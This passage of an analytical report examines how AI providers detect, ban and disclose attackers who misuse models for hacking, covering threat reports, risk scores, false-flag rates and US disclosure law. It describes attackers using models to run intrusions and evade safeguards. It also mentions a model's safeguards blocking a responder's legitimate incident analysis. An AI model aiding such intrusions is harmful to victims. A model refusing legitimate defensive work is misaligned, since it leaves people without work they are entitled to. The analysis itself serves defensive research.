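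Small habits also help show where users are. One group of ChatGPT users wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy but gave their instructions in simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of the mainland. They connected through VPNs and worked mostly during mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that they were probably in mainland China. But the characters are better evidence of where the users learned to write than of where they were, and the working hours don't rule out Hong Kong, which is in the same time zone.

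Attackers may reveal less about themselves as they hand more work to agents. GTG-50020's operator started attacks from a saved file for each target, which gives an attacker fewer chances to make careless remarks. But agents also need notes, and GTG-10007's agents kept target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions from one session to the next. A provider that stored those sessions could learn a great deal about the campaign.

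## What do providers' threat reports show about the limits of detection?

Information that attackers reveal to a model helps investigators only if the provider notices the attackers. Threat reports cover the attackers a provider noticed, so they can't show how many it missed. But some reports describe how the provider found an attacker and how long the attacker had been active, which is indirect evidence of what the provider's systems overlook.

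### How providers found their cases

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) is unusually open about the limits of its detection. Its first case is GTG-2002, a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. Anthropic found this person through "ad hoc threat hunting", in which analysts look for attackers instead of waiting for an alert. It then began building a classifier so that its standard enforcement process would catch similar behaviour, which suggests that the process hadn't reliably done so before.

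Ad hoc hunting also exposed a Chinese actor who had used Claude in a nine-month campaign against Vietnam. Anthropic thinks the actor broke into major telecommunications companies and government databases. The actor used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK, including password attacks and ways of gaining higher privileges on a machine, so it probably made many suspicious requests. But legitimate security testers make many of the same requests, which makes such a user hard to pick out.

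Anthropic's automated checks caught the North Korean group behind Contagious Interview much sooner. The campaign sends software developers malware disguised as job tests. The group opened four accounts on 22 October 2024, and the checks banned two of them before anyone had sent a prompt. The attackers then abandoned the other two. They had used IP addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported, which is probably how the checks recognised them. An attacker with a new server might have avoided detection. The bans didn't stop the wider campaign, which has compromised more than 140 victims, according to outside researchers.

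Providers learned of some cases from outsiders. Anthropic found many accounts belonging to North Korean remote workers through public reporting, then found more through private exchanges of threat intelligence. In September 2026, Anthropic said a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner had led it to a Russian influence operation. OpenAI apparently learned of the SesameOp account from Microsoft, and Anthropic seems to have learned of the Mexican government attacks from Gambit.

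These cases are too few and too carefully chosen to show what share of attackers the automated systems catch. Those systems have also changed since 2025. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has expanded its classifiers and now blocks some requests on its most capable models in real time, including requests to develop ransomware. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it published in September 2026. The safeguards may be working, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if the attackers who got past them were better at hiding.

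### How long attackers have before a ban

Anthropic's reports don't give a typical time from first misuse to ban. The best available substitute is the length of some campaigns: nine months for the one against Vietnam, a month for the hacktivist GTG-50029, and about three weeks for the ShinyHunters affiliates' use of one stolen key. These lengths don't measure detection delay, because a provider may notice an attacker in the first week and keep watching to find the other accounts, or the attacker may stop before anyone notices.

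The attacks themselves can be much faster. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another operation collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. A ban the next day would preserve evidence and might protect the next victim, but it would be too late for the company that lost control of its cloud systems.

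Malware can spread even sooner. Anthropic used Clio, its automated tool for analysing conversations while protecting users' privacy, to find a Russian-speaking malware developer. Samples of the developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code. The uploads came from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, which suggested to Anthropic that the developer may already have been using the malware on victims. Developers also upload their own malware to see whether scanners detect it, so the uploads alone don't prove it was in use. But if the developer was already sending it out, Anthropic would have had less than two hours to stop it.

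An average time to ban would be useful, but it could mislead because it would include only the attackers a provider caught. If a provider banned five attackers after two weeks each, while five others had been working unnoticed for six months, it would report an average of two weeks.

The provider may not know when the misuse began. If it deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days and a classifier first flags an account in its third month, it can see when the account opened but not what the user asked for in the first few weeks. If the misuse began in those weeks, the provider would underestimate how long it took to detect.

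### What each company publishes

The table compares Anthropic's reports with OpenAI's from October 2025 and June 2026, Google's from February and May 2026, and Microsoft's posts on SesameOp and the CaptiveCrunch hotel Wi-Fi attacks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Six cyber groups in September 2026 | Three cyber cases in October 2025, none in June 2026 | Several groups and malware families in each report | One per post |
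| Indicators | None for GTG-1002, but some for most of the 2026 groups | Describes the malware, but not which code matched | Describes the malware and how it works | 12 for CaptiveCrunch, with dates |
| Time from first misuse to ban | Only the length of some campaigns | None in June 2026 | None for PROMPTSPY | None for SesameOp |
| How the company found the case | Explained for some cases | Not explained in June 2026 | From Gemini, Mandiant's investigations and its own research | SesameOp came from an investigation of a break-in |
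| Harm to victims | Often counts targets and stolen data, without naming victims | None confirmed for the Chinese-language hacking cluster | Phishing by UNC6418, and a zero-day it may have stopped | One unnamed organisation for SesameOp |
| Stated confidence | High for GTG-1002, no level for GTG-20006 | Mostly words such as "likely" | High that AI helped with the zero-day | Gives reasons for linking CaptiveCrunch to Russia |
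| Error rates | None | None | None | None |

Some of these differences arise because Microsoft began its SesameOp investigation with a break-in, while OpenAI and Anthropic usually have to start with their own users' activity. Anthropic can say more about victims than OpenAI can because Claude itself ran many of the attacks Anthropic has reported.

The number of published cases is a poor guide to which model attackers prefer. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but that total includes scams and influence operations as well as hacking. None of the case titles in OpenAI's February 2026 report mentions an intrusion, and the company's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers only two influence operations. Hackers may have been using ChatGPT less, or OpenAI may have chosen to write about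 something else.

### Anthropic's 832 accounts

The study by Guru and colleagues comes closest to a statistical picture of AI misuse for hacking. It covers 832 accounts banned from March 2025 to March 2026. The researchers summarised what each user had done, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to ATT&CK, which gave them 13,873 observations.

The study includes only accounts with enough detail, so it likely leaves out attackers Anthropic never noticed and accounts it banned too early to learn much about. Because Anthropic didn't publish the total number of bans, readers can't tell whether the 832 accounts are most of them or a small fraction.

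Anthropic also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, because an attack that lacks one essential ingredient should fail. Anthropic adds them instead. In a hypothetical example, a user who wrote working malware but has no known victim scores 8 out of 10 for threat profile, 8 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. Multiplying these scores gives zero, while adding them gives 16 out of 30.

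Adding makes sense for deciding which users deserve attention, since a provider wants to catch a malware author before there is a victim. But it means someone can get a high score without attacking anybody. Guru and colleagues say the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. In the same period, more of the observed activity involved finding accounts inside a compromised network and stealing data automatically, and less involved phishing or developing new attack tools. This fits Anthropic's view that attackers are using AI more during break-ins and less to prepare for them.

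Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If Anthropic became better at spotting people who were already inside a victim's network, these attackers would make up a larger share of the bans even if their share of all attackers stayed the same.

Better detection could also have raised the scores. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which used an earlier set of Anthropic's data, lists the number of "detection hits" among the signals behind Anthropic's risk ratings. If the final score still counted them, a user whose behavior hadn't changed could have scored higher because Anthropic had added detectors. In its later description, Anthropic doesn't mention detection hits by name but says the score draws on its safety classifiers.

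The rise was also mostly from low to medium. Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of the users in its set were rated high or critical. The increase is therefore evidence that more of the users Anthropic caught and studied were moderately worrying, but much weaker evidence that more attacks succeeded.

The 54 users (6.5%) who used AI for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for everyone in the study. No other technique predicted a high score as well. The scoring method may account for part of this link, however, because Anthropic describes lateral movement as among the activities it weights most heavily.

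Other signs that analysts traditionally use were only weakly related to the risk score. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, reports that the least skilled users had used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, the ranking of users hardly changed, so the ranking doesn't depend much on the judgement about skill. To show that it identifies the most dangerous people, Anthropic would have to compare it with what happened to victims.

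Guru and colleagues saw surprisingly little use of some standard methods of attack. Exploitation of Active Directory, the system many companies use to manage their employees' accounts, was relatively rare, as was manipulation of cloud services. Attackers may already have good tools for this work, or they may do it with another company's model. Anthropic may also miss such requests because they look like ordinary system administration. The study can't show which explanation is right, and only the last would be a failure of detection.

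### What Verizon compared

Verizon's annual data breach report seems an obvious place to connect misuse records to real attacks, since it contains data on both. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches, and Anthropic supplied data on 793 of the users it had banned. The median user had sought AI help with 15 techniques, and a few had asked about 40 or 50.

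But Verizon reports no link between any of these users and any incident. It compares only totals, such as how common phishing was in each dataset. It doesn't say outright whether it looked for or found individual matches, but its method would have made them almost impossible. Verizon asks the organisations that contribute incidents to leave out anything that could identify the people or companies involved. It says that even if it had private information about a famous breach, it would be "unable to correlate it with our dataset due to its anonymization".

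The two datasets also cover different periods. Verizon's incidents took place between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, while its data from Anthropic runs from March 2025 to February 2026, so they overlap for only eight months. An attacker who started in December 2025 could be in Anthropic's data but not in Verizon's incidents.

Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but it was the first step in only 16% of real breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. That is reasonable, but AI could also be helping attackers send the same number of phishing emails with less work, or defraud individuals, whom Verizon's report doesn't cover.

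Exploiting software flaws made up 32% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting in, and its share of first steps in real breaches grew from 20% to 31%. Verizon calls this concerning, but it didn't know which of the breaches involved AI, so the similar figures don't show that AI caused the growth.

Verizon also checked whether attackers were using AI for unusual methods. For each technique in Anthropic's data, it counted how many malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue used it. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none, so most users were asking for help with techniques defenders already know.

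This is good evidence about the users Anthropic caught, but it can't rule out new kinds of attack. As Verizon acknowledges, the count leaves out any method that ATT&CK doesn't cover. One example is the AI orchestration that made GTG-1002 unusual. Providers probably also recognise familiar attacks more easily, so the data may be missing the attackers with the most unusual methods.

### Selection and commercial interests

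Each provider decides which cases to make public. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, calls providers' threat reports marketing, intended to win customers' trust by showing that the company detected an attack, intervened, stopped it and added protections. A company can't present an attack it missed entirely in that way. A provider may also benefit from describing how much attackers achieved with its model, because that advertises how capable the model is.

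OpenAI's June 2026 report is a clear example of how a company's choice of cases can serve its own interests. In one operation, accounts probably run from China spread claims that AI data centres were raising American families' electricity bills. In the other, accounts criticised US technology policy and tariffs, and OpenAI connected them to a network that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI needs data centres and its users' trust, so it had an interest in publicising both operations. Neither seems to have reached many people. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the data-centre campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. It gave the tariff campaign the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads.

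That openness is one reason not to dismiss the findings. Information that embarrasses a provider is also more believable, because the provider gains little by inventing it. Anthropic, for example, had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate how long the attacker in Vietnam had used its model.

Forrester defends the reports mainly by arguing that only model providers can see this activity, so security teams that dismiss the reports as hype lose evidence they can't get elsewhere. This is mostly right, although attackers' exposed servers occasionally reveal the same conversations. Nobody outside a provider can count its bans or test its classifiers.

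Forrester also complains that critics expect AI companies to write like the top security vendors. The complaint is fair when a report only warns people about a new method, but a provider that accuses a government needs the same evidence as anyone else making that accusation.

### What outsiders would need

The most useful addition to a report on a single case would be the dates when the misuse began, when a person or system first noticed it, and when the provider imposed the ban. These would let readers distinguish slow detection from a deliberate decision to keep watching. The provider should also say whether the lead came from a classifier, an analyst or an outsider, because a provider that learns of most attackers from outsiders has a different problem from one that spots them itself but acts slowly.

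Outsiders also need to know the evidence for each claim. Anthropic could separate what it saw in its logs from what the attacker said and what another company reported, and state its confidence in each step. For GTG-20006, that would show how much of the link to Midnight Blizzard came from Microsoft. Dated indicators would let victims search their own records. If a victim confirmed the intrusion, the provider could say so without naming the victim.

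To let others check statistics like those from the 832 accounts, Anthropic would have to publish how many accounts it banned for cyber misuse in each half of the year, how many had enough detail for the study, and how it changed its detection systems during the year. It could also apply the same detectors and scoring rules to the records it still has from both halves. If the rise from 33% to 56% nearly disappeared, better detection would be the likely explanation. If most of the rise remained, the case for a real change among the users Anthropic catches would be much stronger.

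Publishing some of this information would help attackers. A criminal who learns that a classifier took six weeks to detect one campaign can estimate how long the next might last. Providers could show the sensitive details to an independent reviewer and publish the reviewer's conclusions along with the totals. The reviewer would also need a random sample of ordinary bans, because a provider's best cases reveal little about its usual mistakes.

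## How likely is it that a flagged account or a match is right?

A detector that judges 99.9% of accounts correctly can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because very few accounts belong to intruders. The share of accounts that belong to intruders is called the base rate. For matches, the base rate is the share of compared pairs in which both records belong to the same operation, and it is usually even smaller.

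### Why most flags can be wrong

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) explained this fallacy using the example of a medical test that gives the right answer 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the illness. If a million people take the test, it identifies 99 of the 100 who are ill, but it also comes back positive for about 10,000 healthy people. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

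Axelsson then imagined an office network that generates a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten records. If a detector caught all of those records but also raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be right. If it raised a false alarm on one in 100,000, about two thirds would be right. Catching more of the intrusive records made much less difference, since a detector with the lower false-alarm rate that caught only 70% of them would still be right in 58% of its alarms. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring a detector that was usually wrong.

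The same calculation works for an AI provider, here with invented numbers. The provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to intruders. Its detector flags 90% of the intruders' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That makes 900 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags are right.

| Detector | Intruders flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
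|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches all, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.001% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |

The share of flags that are right depends just as much on the number of intruders. If there were 10,000 intruders, about 8% of the first detector's flags would be right.

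A flag is still useful because it raises the chance that an account belongs to an intruder from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 110. That is enough to justify a closer look, but not a ban. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies the argument to users, and proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. AI providers do something similar. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an account that reaches a set risk threshold may get a deeper automated review, and in some cases a person reviews it too.

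### What error rates have researchers published?

The example's false-flag rate of 0.1% is fairly optimistic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor for Beam, a model made by Reflection AI. The monitor reads the model's internal activity as it runs and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) for signs of cyber misuse. At one setting, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the main test and wrongly flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations.

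The false alarm rate depended heavily on the kind of work. At the same setting, the monitor flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions but 5.73% of 750 harmless security requests. A stricter setting cut these rates to 0.09% and 2.00%, but it also cut the share of harmful requests caught in the security test from 78.7% to 67.6%. The gap between programmers and security professionals is probably even larger than the gap between these rates, because a coding session contains many requests, each of which could trigger a false alarm.

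*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) similarly found that the classifiers it tested wrongly flagged 1.50% of questions from a general chemistry test and 26.05% from a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so better technology should help. But for now, experts doing legitimate work are much more likely than other users to be flagged.

These rates are for single requests or sessions, but providers ban accounts. A programmer who has 200 harmless sessions in a year, each with an independent 0.09% chance of a false flag, has about a one-in-six chance of being flagged at least once. In practice, false flags would fall repeatedly on the same people, because someone whose work looks suspicious today will probably do similar work tomorrow. A provider that waits for several flags before banning an account will therefore spare most ordinary programmers, but it could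 still ban a security researcher whose flags all have the same innocent cause.

A published rate can also be misleading in other ways:

- **A refusal rate isn't a false-positive rate.** Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that their system refused 0.05% of real traffic. That total includes correct refusals, so it gives an upper limit on the wrong ones.
- **Zero mistakes in a test doesn't mean zero mistakes in use.** At the stricter setting, three general-purpose models that Alfano and colleagues used as classifiers flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions. A test of that size can't rule out a rate of 0.12%, which is higher than the rate in the invented example.
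- **Developers can count doubtful cases either way.** *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of either 11.70% or 1.51% for the same run of one detector, depending on how the researchers counted cases that it referred to a person. It referred 68.5% of all traffic.

Some companies publish no false-positive rate. *SITO* (2026), an outside test of a commercial text-safety service, measured false positives in six categories for which the vendor gave no figure. In three of those categories, including social engineering, only 18% to 36% of flags would be right if 1% of messages were harmful. The harmless test messages resembled harmful ones, so the service would probably do better on ordinary traffic.

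*GPT-5.6 Security* (Pignati, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI security tools, reports that OpenAI's monitor catches 81.6% of cyber misuse and 94.8% of biological misuse in tests. Those figures suggest that OpenAI misses a larger share of hackers than of would-be bioweapon makers, but they don't show how many of its flags are right.

### What does another trace add?

Investigators can improve the odds by searching flagged accounts for a trace of a known attack, such as an obscure domain. In the invented example, 900 flagged accounts belong to intruders and 100,000 don't. Suppose half of the intruders' accounts contain such a trace, and 1 in 2,000 of the others do. That leaves 450 intruders' accounts and 50 others, so the odds are 9 to 1 that an account with both a flag and a trace belongs to an intruder.

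The trace is 1,000 times more likely to appear in an intruder's account than in someone else's. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by it is a quicker way to do the calculation: 900 to 100,000 becomes 9 to 1.

The ratio has to be for flagged accounts, though, rather than accounts in general. Many innocent flagged users will be security researchers, who also paste domains from threat reports into chatbots. If 1 in 200 of the innocent flagged accounts had the trace, instead of 1 in 2,000, there would be 500 innocent people for every 450 intruders, and an account with the trace would be slightly more likely to belong to an innocent person.

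Analysts can go wrong even more easily with a second trace. Suppose the account also contains the IP address that the domain points to. People who copied the domain from a report probably copied the address too. Say that 90% of the intruders who have the domain also have the address, as do 45% of the innocent people who have the domain. Among accounts with the domain, the address is then only twice as likely in an intruder's, so it raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1. An analyst who knew only that the address is 1,000 times as likely in an intruder's account overall, and multiplied by that instead, would get 9,000 to 1.

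Analysts can multiply the full ratios only if the traces are independent, both among intruders and among everyone else. Otherwise, they have to estimate how much the second trace adds given the first. If the address always comes with the domain, it adds nothing, but an unpublished hostname from inside the victim's network could add a great deal.

### Why do bulk comparisons produce false matches?

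So far, the investigators have judged one account at a time. Suppose the provider instead compares all 100,000 or so flagged accounts with 20,000 reported incidents, again with invented numbers, which makes 2 billion pairs. If an unrelated account and incident have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a certain kind of trace, the comparison will still produce about 2,000 false matches.

If 500 of the pairs belong together and the comparison finds 400 of them, only one match in six is right, even though the chance that any one pair matches by coincidence is one in a million. Treating that figure as the chance that a match is wrong is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

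Coincidental matches also come in clusters. If 500 of the flagged accounts and 40 of the incidents involve the same shared VPN address, that address produces 20,000 matching pairs, nearly all of them false. Analysts should therefore remove widely shared addresses before comparing the records.

They can also reduce the number of pairs by comparing each incident only with accounts that were active in the same week. If the records are spread evenly over a year, about 40 million pairs remain, and the number of false matches falls from 2,000 to about 40. However, they then miss attackers who wrote their malware months earlier.

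A match is more likely to be right when a responder asks about a single incident and already has good reason to suspect a particular provider's model. Comparing one incident with 100,000 flagged accounts produces a false match about one time in ten. If the right account is flagged and the search finds it in half of such inquiries, about five out of six matches will be right. In the bulk comparison, the search found the right account for only 400 of the 20,000 incidents, or 2%. The trace is equally distinctive in both cases, so the responder's matches are more reliable because of the evidence the responder already had.

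If the provider searched all 100 million of its accounts for the same trace, it would expect about 100 false matches. A wider search makes sense only for a trace much rarer than one in a million, such as a long random encryption key.

### How many operations does nobody see?

Matches can also help estimate how many attackers neither side has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method is called capture-recapture.

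Suppose providers list 800 operations in which attackers used AI, responders list 200, and 20 are on both lists. The providers found 10% of the responders' operations. If they also found 10% of the operations that responders missed, their 800 are 10% of all operations, so the total is 8,000. The two lists contain 980 different operations, so about 7,000 are on neither.

The estimate is very sensitive to mistakes in matching, because it divides by the small number of operations on both lists:

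| What the analysts discover later | New estimate |
|---|---|
| They missed another 20 operations that were on both lists | 4,000 |
| Ten of their 20 matches were coincidences | 16,000 |
| 200 of the providers' 800 operations were really security tests, none of them among the 20 matches | 6,000 |

The estimate also depends on chance. If 15 operations had happened to appear on both lists instead of 20, it would be about 10,700, and with 25 it would be 6,400.

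The method also assumes that operations on one list are as likely as any others to be on the second. That is doubtful, because careless attackers are easier for both providers and responders to find. Imagine 10,000 operations, 1,000 of them careless. Providers find 500 of the careless ones and 300 of the rest, while responders find 150 and 50. The lists are as long as before, but about 77 operations would be on both. The estimate would be about 2,100 operations, roughly a fifth of the true number.

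Tips between the two sides have the same effect. Anthropic seems to have learned of the attacks on the Mexican government from Gambit Security, so one discovery would put that operation on both lists. Attackers who run open-weight models privately would mostly be on neither list, and the estimate would largely leave them out.

Some kinds of dependence instead make the estimate too high. For example, if a provider bans an attacker before any break-in, responders will never see that operation, so the lists overlap less than they would by chance. A third list, such as police cases, would help analysts test for these problems.

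Verizon's anonymised data can't supply the number of operations on both lists.

### Why is it so hard to check who was right?

To measure how often a provider is wrong, someone has to know which accounts really belonged to attackers. Appeals give a little evidence of this. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans in the first half of 2026. Users appealed against about 3.5% of the bans, and roughly one appeal in ten succeeded. In the previous six months, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts and received 52,000 appeals, of which 1,700, or about 3%, succeeded.

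None of these percentages is an error rate. They cover all kinds of violation, including using Claude from an unsupported country. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts is unlikely to appeal for each one, and an innocent user may switch to another company's model instead of appealing. The rise in successful appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously.

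Even a careful review may not separate security professionals from attackers. OpenAI measured how often GPT-6 Astra would write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows a flaw is real. The model completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard access and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. The work could be legitimate in both cases, but OpenAI knew more about the vetted users.

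Vetting should remove many innocent people from the pool of suspicious accounts, but it doesn't prevent all mistakes. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* says approved users may still be blocked from security work they are allowed to do. An attacker could also take over a vetted account.

Incident responders are perhaps the easiest to mistake for attackers. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team asked a commercial AI model to analyze the attack logs. According to the security vendor ThreatDown, the model's safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. An account used this way could match almost every trace of the incident except its timing.

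Sometimes it isn't clear whether a flag should count as correct. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who, while experimenting with a coding agent, accidentally creates a working exploit that can spread by itself. A flag on that account would correctly identify dangerous code, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the user intended harm.

Unreported attacks can also make correct flags look wrong. Suppose a provider treats a flag as correct only if it can match the account to a reported attack. If victims report 15% of cybercrime, as the US Justice Department found, then at most about 135 of the 900 intruders in the invented example could pass this test. The other 765 would look like false alarms. Training the next detector on these results would teach it to ignore real attackers.

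When the right answers aren't known, researchers usually have a person or a model label the test data. Alfano and colleagues used a model to label the data for their monitor and left out passages on which its analysis didn't reach a clear answer. Leaving these out is reasonable for training, but the published error rates then exclude many of the cases most likely to confuse a provider.

Penetration tests could provide better data. Companies often hire testers to break into their systems, and some testers use AI. If the testers recorded which AI accounts they used, analysts could try to match accounts to break-ins without seeing those records, then check the records to count how many matches they missed and how many they got wrong. Real attackers would be harder to match because they have more reason to hide.

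### What does a wrong accusation cost?

How sure a provider needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Keeping an account's logs for longer does little harm to an innocent user, so a 1% chance that the user is an intruder may be enough. Banning an account is more serious. In the invented example, 500 accounts had both a flag and a trace, and the odds were 9 to 1 that any one of them belonged to an intruder. If the provider banned them all, 50 innocent customers would lose their accounts. If one of those customers was a software company whose product runs on the model, its own customers could lose their service too.

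The provider can decide how sure it must be before acting by comparing the harm of wrongly punishing a user with the harm of missing an intruder. If it thinks one wrongful ban is as bad as leaving four intruders active, it should ban an account only when it is at least 80% sure. If it thinks one wrongful report to the police is as bad as leaving 99 intruders unreported, it should be at least 99% sure before reporting. Odds of 9 to 1 that the user is an intruder, or 90%, would justify the ban but not the report. To report the user, the provider would need another independent trace that is at least 11 times more likely to appear in an intruder's account than in an innocent user's.

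Milder responses make sense when the evidence is weak. In March 2026, OpenAI described account enforcement as "a relatively coarse-grained tool" and expected its monitor to flag some valuable work. OpenAI can warn a user or restrict access to the most advanced cyber features before suspending the account. Business customers can also label requests with an identifier for each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

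A wrong match can also harm the victim of the attack. If the freight company's responders matched the break-in to the wrong account, they might reset the passwords mentioned in that account's conversations and leave the stolen ones working. The real intruder could then log in again while investigators were questioning somebody else.

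## What may a provider lawfully disclose?

A correct match helps a victim little if the provider can't lawfully share it. Suppose the freight company's responders send the provider the rented server's address and ask what it knows. The provider could confirm that the address is in its logs, name the account holder, or hand over the conversation in which the break-in took place. The law treats these three disclosures differently, and the rules also change if the request comes from the police or from another country.

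US law matters most because the largest providers are American. The table assumes that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbot conversations, which is uncertain. It also assumes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) is in force, which has not always been the case.

| | Victim or another company | US police or agency | Foreign police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, such as a server address | Yes, with protection from lawsuits | Yes, but protection from lawsuits depends on the route | Usually, without CISA 2015's protection |
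| Account details | Yes, unless a contract or another law forbids it | With a subpoena or under an exception | US law usually allows it, but other countries' laws may not |
| Conversation | Only under an exception, such as consent | With a warrant or under an exception | Usually through a treaty request or a special agreement with the US |

### Conversations and account details

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect messages and files that people keep with outside companies. Section 2702 of the act, as published by FindLaw, separates the contents of communications from other records about a customer, such as names, payment details and network addresses. Unless an exception applies, a company covered by the act may not give contents to anyone or volunteer the other records to a "governmental entity". It may give the other records to anyone else.

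So a provider could tell the freight company which card paid for the account, but couldn't volunteer the same fact to the FBI. The freight company could then tell the FBI itself, because the act restricts the provider, not the victim. A provider still has good reasons not to name an account holder to any company that asks, since its contracts or other privacy laws may forbid it and the account holder may be another victim.

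Most of the exceptions are narrower than they look. A provider may disclose a conversation to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury. An attack on a hospital might qualify, but the theft of a freight company's files wouldn't. The act also defines a governmental entity as an American one, so on a literal reading this exception doesn't let a provider send a conversation directly to police in another country.

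Another exception covers disclosures needed to protect the provider's own rights or property. Anthropic could plausibly rely on it when criminals run attacks on stolen API keys, since they are also stealing its service. It would be harder to use when a paying customer breaks into somebody else's network. A third exception lets a provider give police evidence of a crime if it came across that evidence inadvertently. This fits poorly when the evidence comes from a classifier built to look for hacking.

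Consent is a more promising basis for disclosure in some cases. An attacker is unlikely to agree to disclosure, but many providers' terms say the provider may share data to prevent harm, and a court might treat accepting those terms as consent. If the attacker used a stolen API key, the subscriber is the key's owner, who would probably consent, so a conversation may be easiest to share lawfully when the account holder is innocent.

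### Does the act cover chatbots at all?

Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot conversation falls under the Stored Communications Act. The act covers electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public.

A chatbot doesn't fit easily into the category of electronic communication service, because the user is writing to the provider's machine rather than to another person. In the early 2000s, federal courts held that receiving information from customers online didn't make Amazon or JetBlue one. If the provider is the intended recipient of a prompt, its own consent might be enough to permit disclosure, since the act accepts a recipient's consent.

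The second seems a closer fit, because a model processes what the customer sends. But the ban on disclosing contents applies only if the provider holds them solely to store or process them for the customer, and isn't authorised to access them to provide other services. A company that is allowed to train new models on its users' chats would struggle to meet that condition. A business customer whose contract forbids such use has a better claim to protection. If courts read the act this way, it would protect many companies' prompts but leave out many consumer chats, including those about people's health or marriages.

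A provider that misjudges whether the act applies could face lawsuits from its customers for disclosing protected records, or it may withhold evidence that a victim needs.

### What counts as a cyber threat indicator?

CISA 2015 makes that uncertainty much less important for technical traces. (The law is separate from CISA, the agency within the Department of Homeland Security, or DHS.) Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a company may share a "cyber threat indicator" with other companies or the federal government "notwithstanding any other provision of law". DHS and DOJ's non-binding *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) interprets those words as overriding conflicting federal and state laws, including privacy laws.

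The provider must first establish that there is a cybersecurity threat. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) define this as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm a system or the information on it. The definition excludes speech that the First Amendment protects and actions that only violate a consumer service's terms, so a ban does not by itself establish a threat. A novelist who asks a chatbot for realistic malware might break the usage policy without creating a threat. The freight company's attacker did create one by trying stolen passwords on a real login page.

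Next, the information must be "necessary to describe or identify" something the statute lists, such as scanning for weaknesses, methods of defeating a security control, remote control of hacked machines, or the harm done, including what was stolen. The rented server's address and the script would easily qualify. The login time probably would too, since DHS and DOJ give the time of unauthorised access as an example.

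The list ends with "any other attribute" of a threat, which counts only if no other law prohibits disclosing it. If a detail fits only this last category, an AI provider still has to check whether the Stored Communications Act allows it to share that detail.

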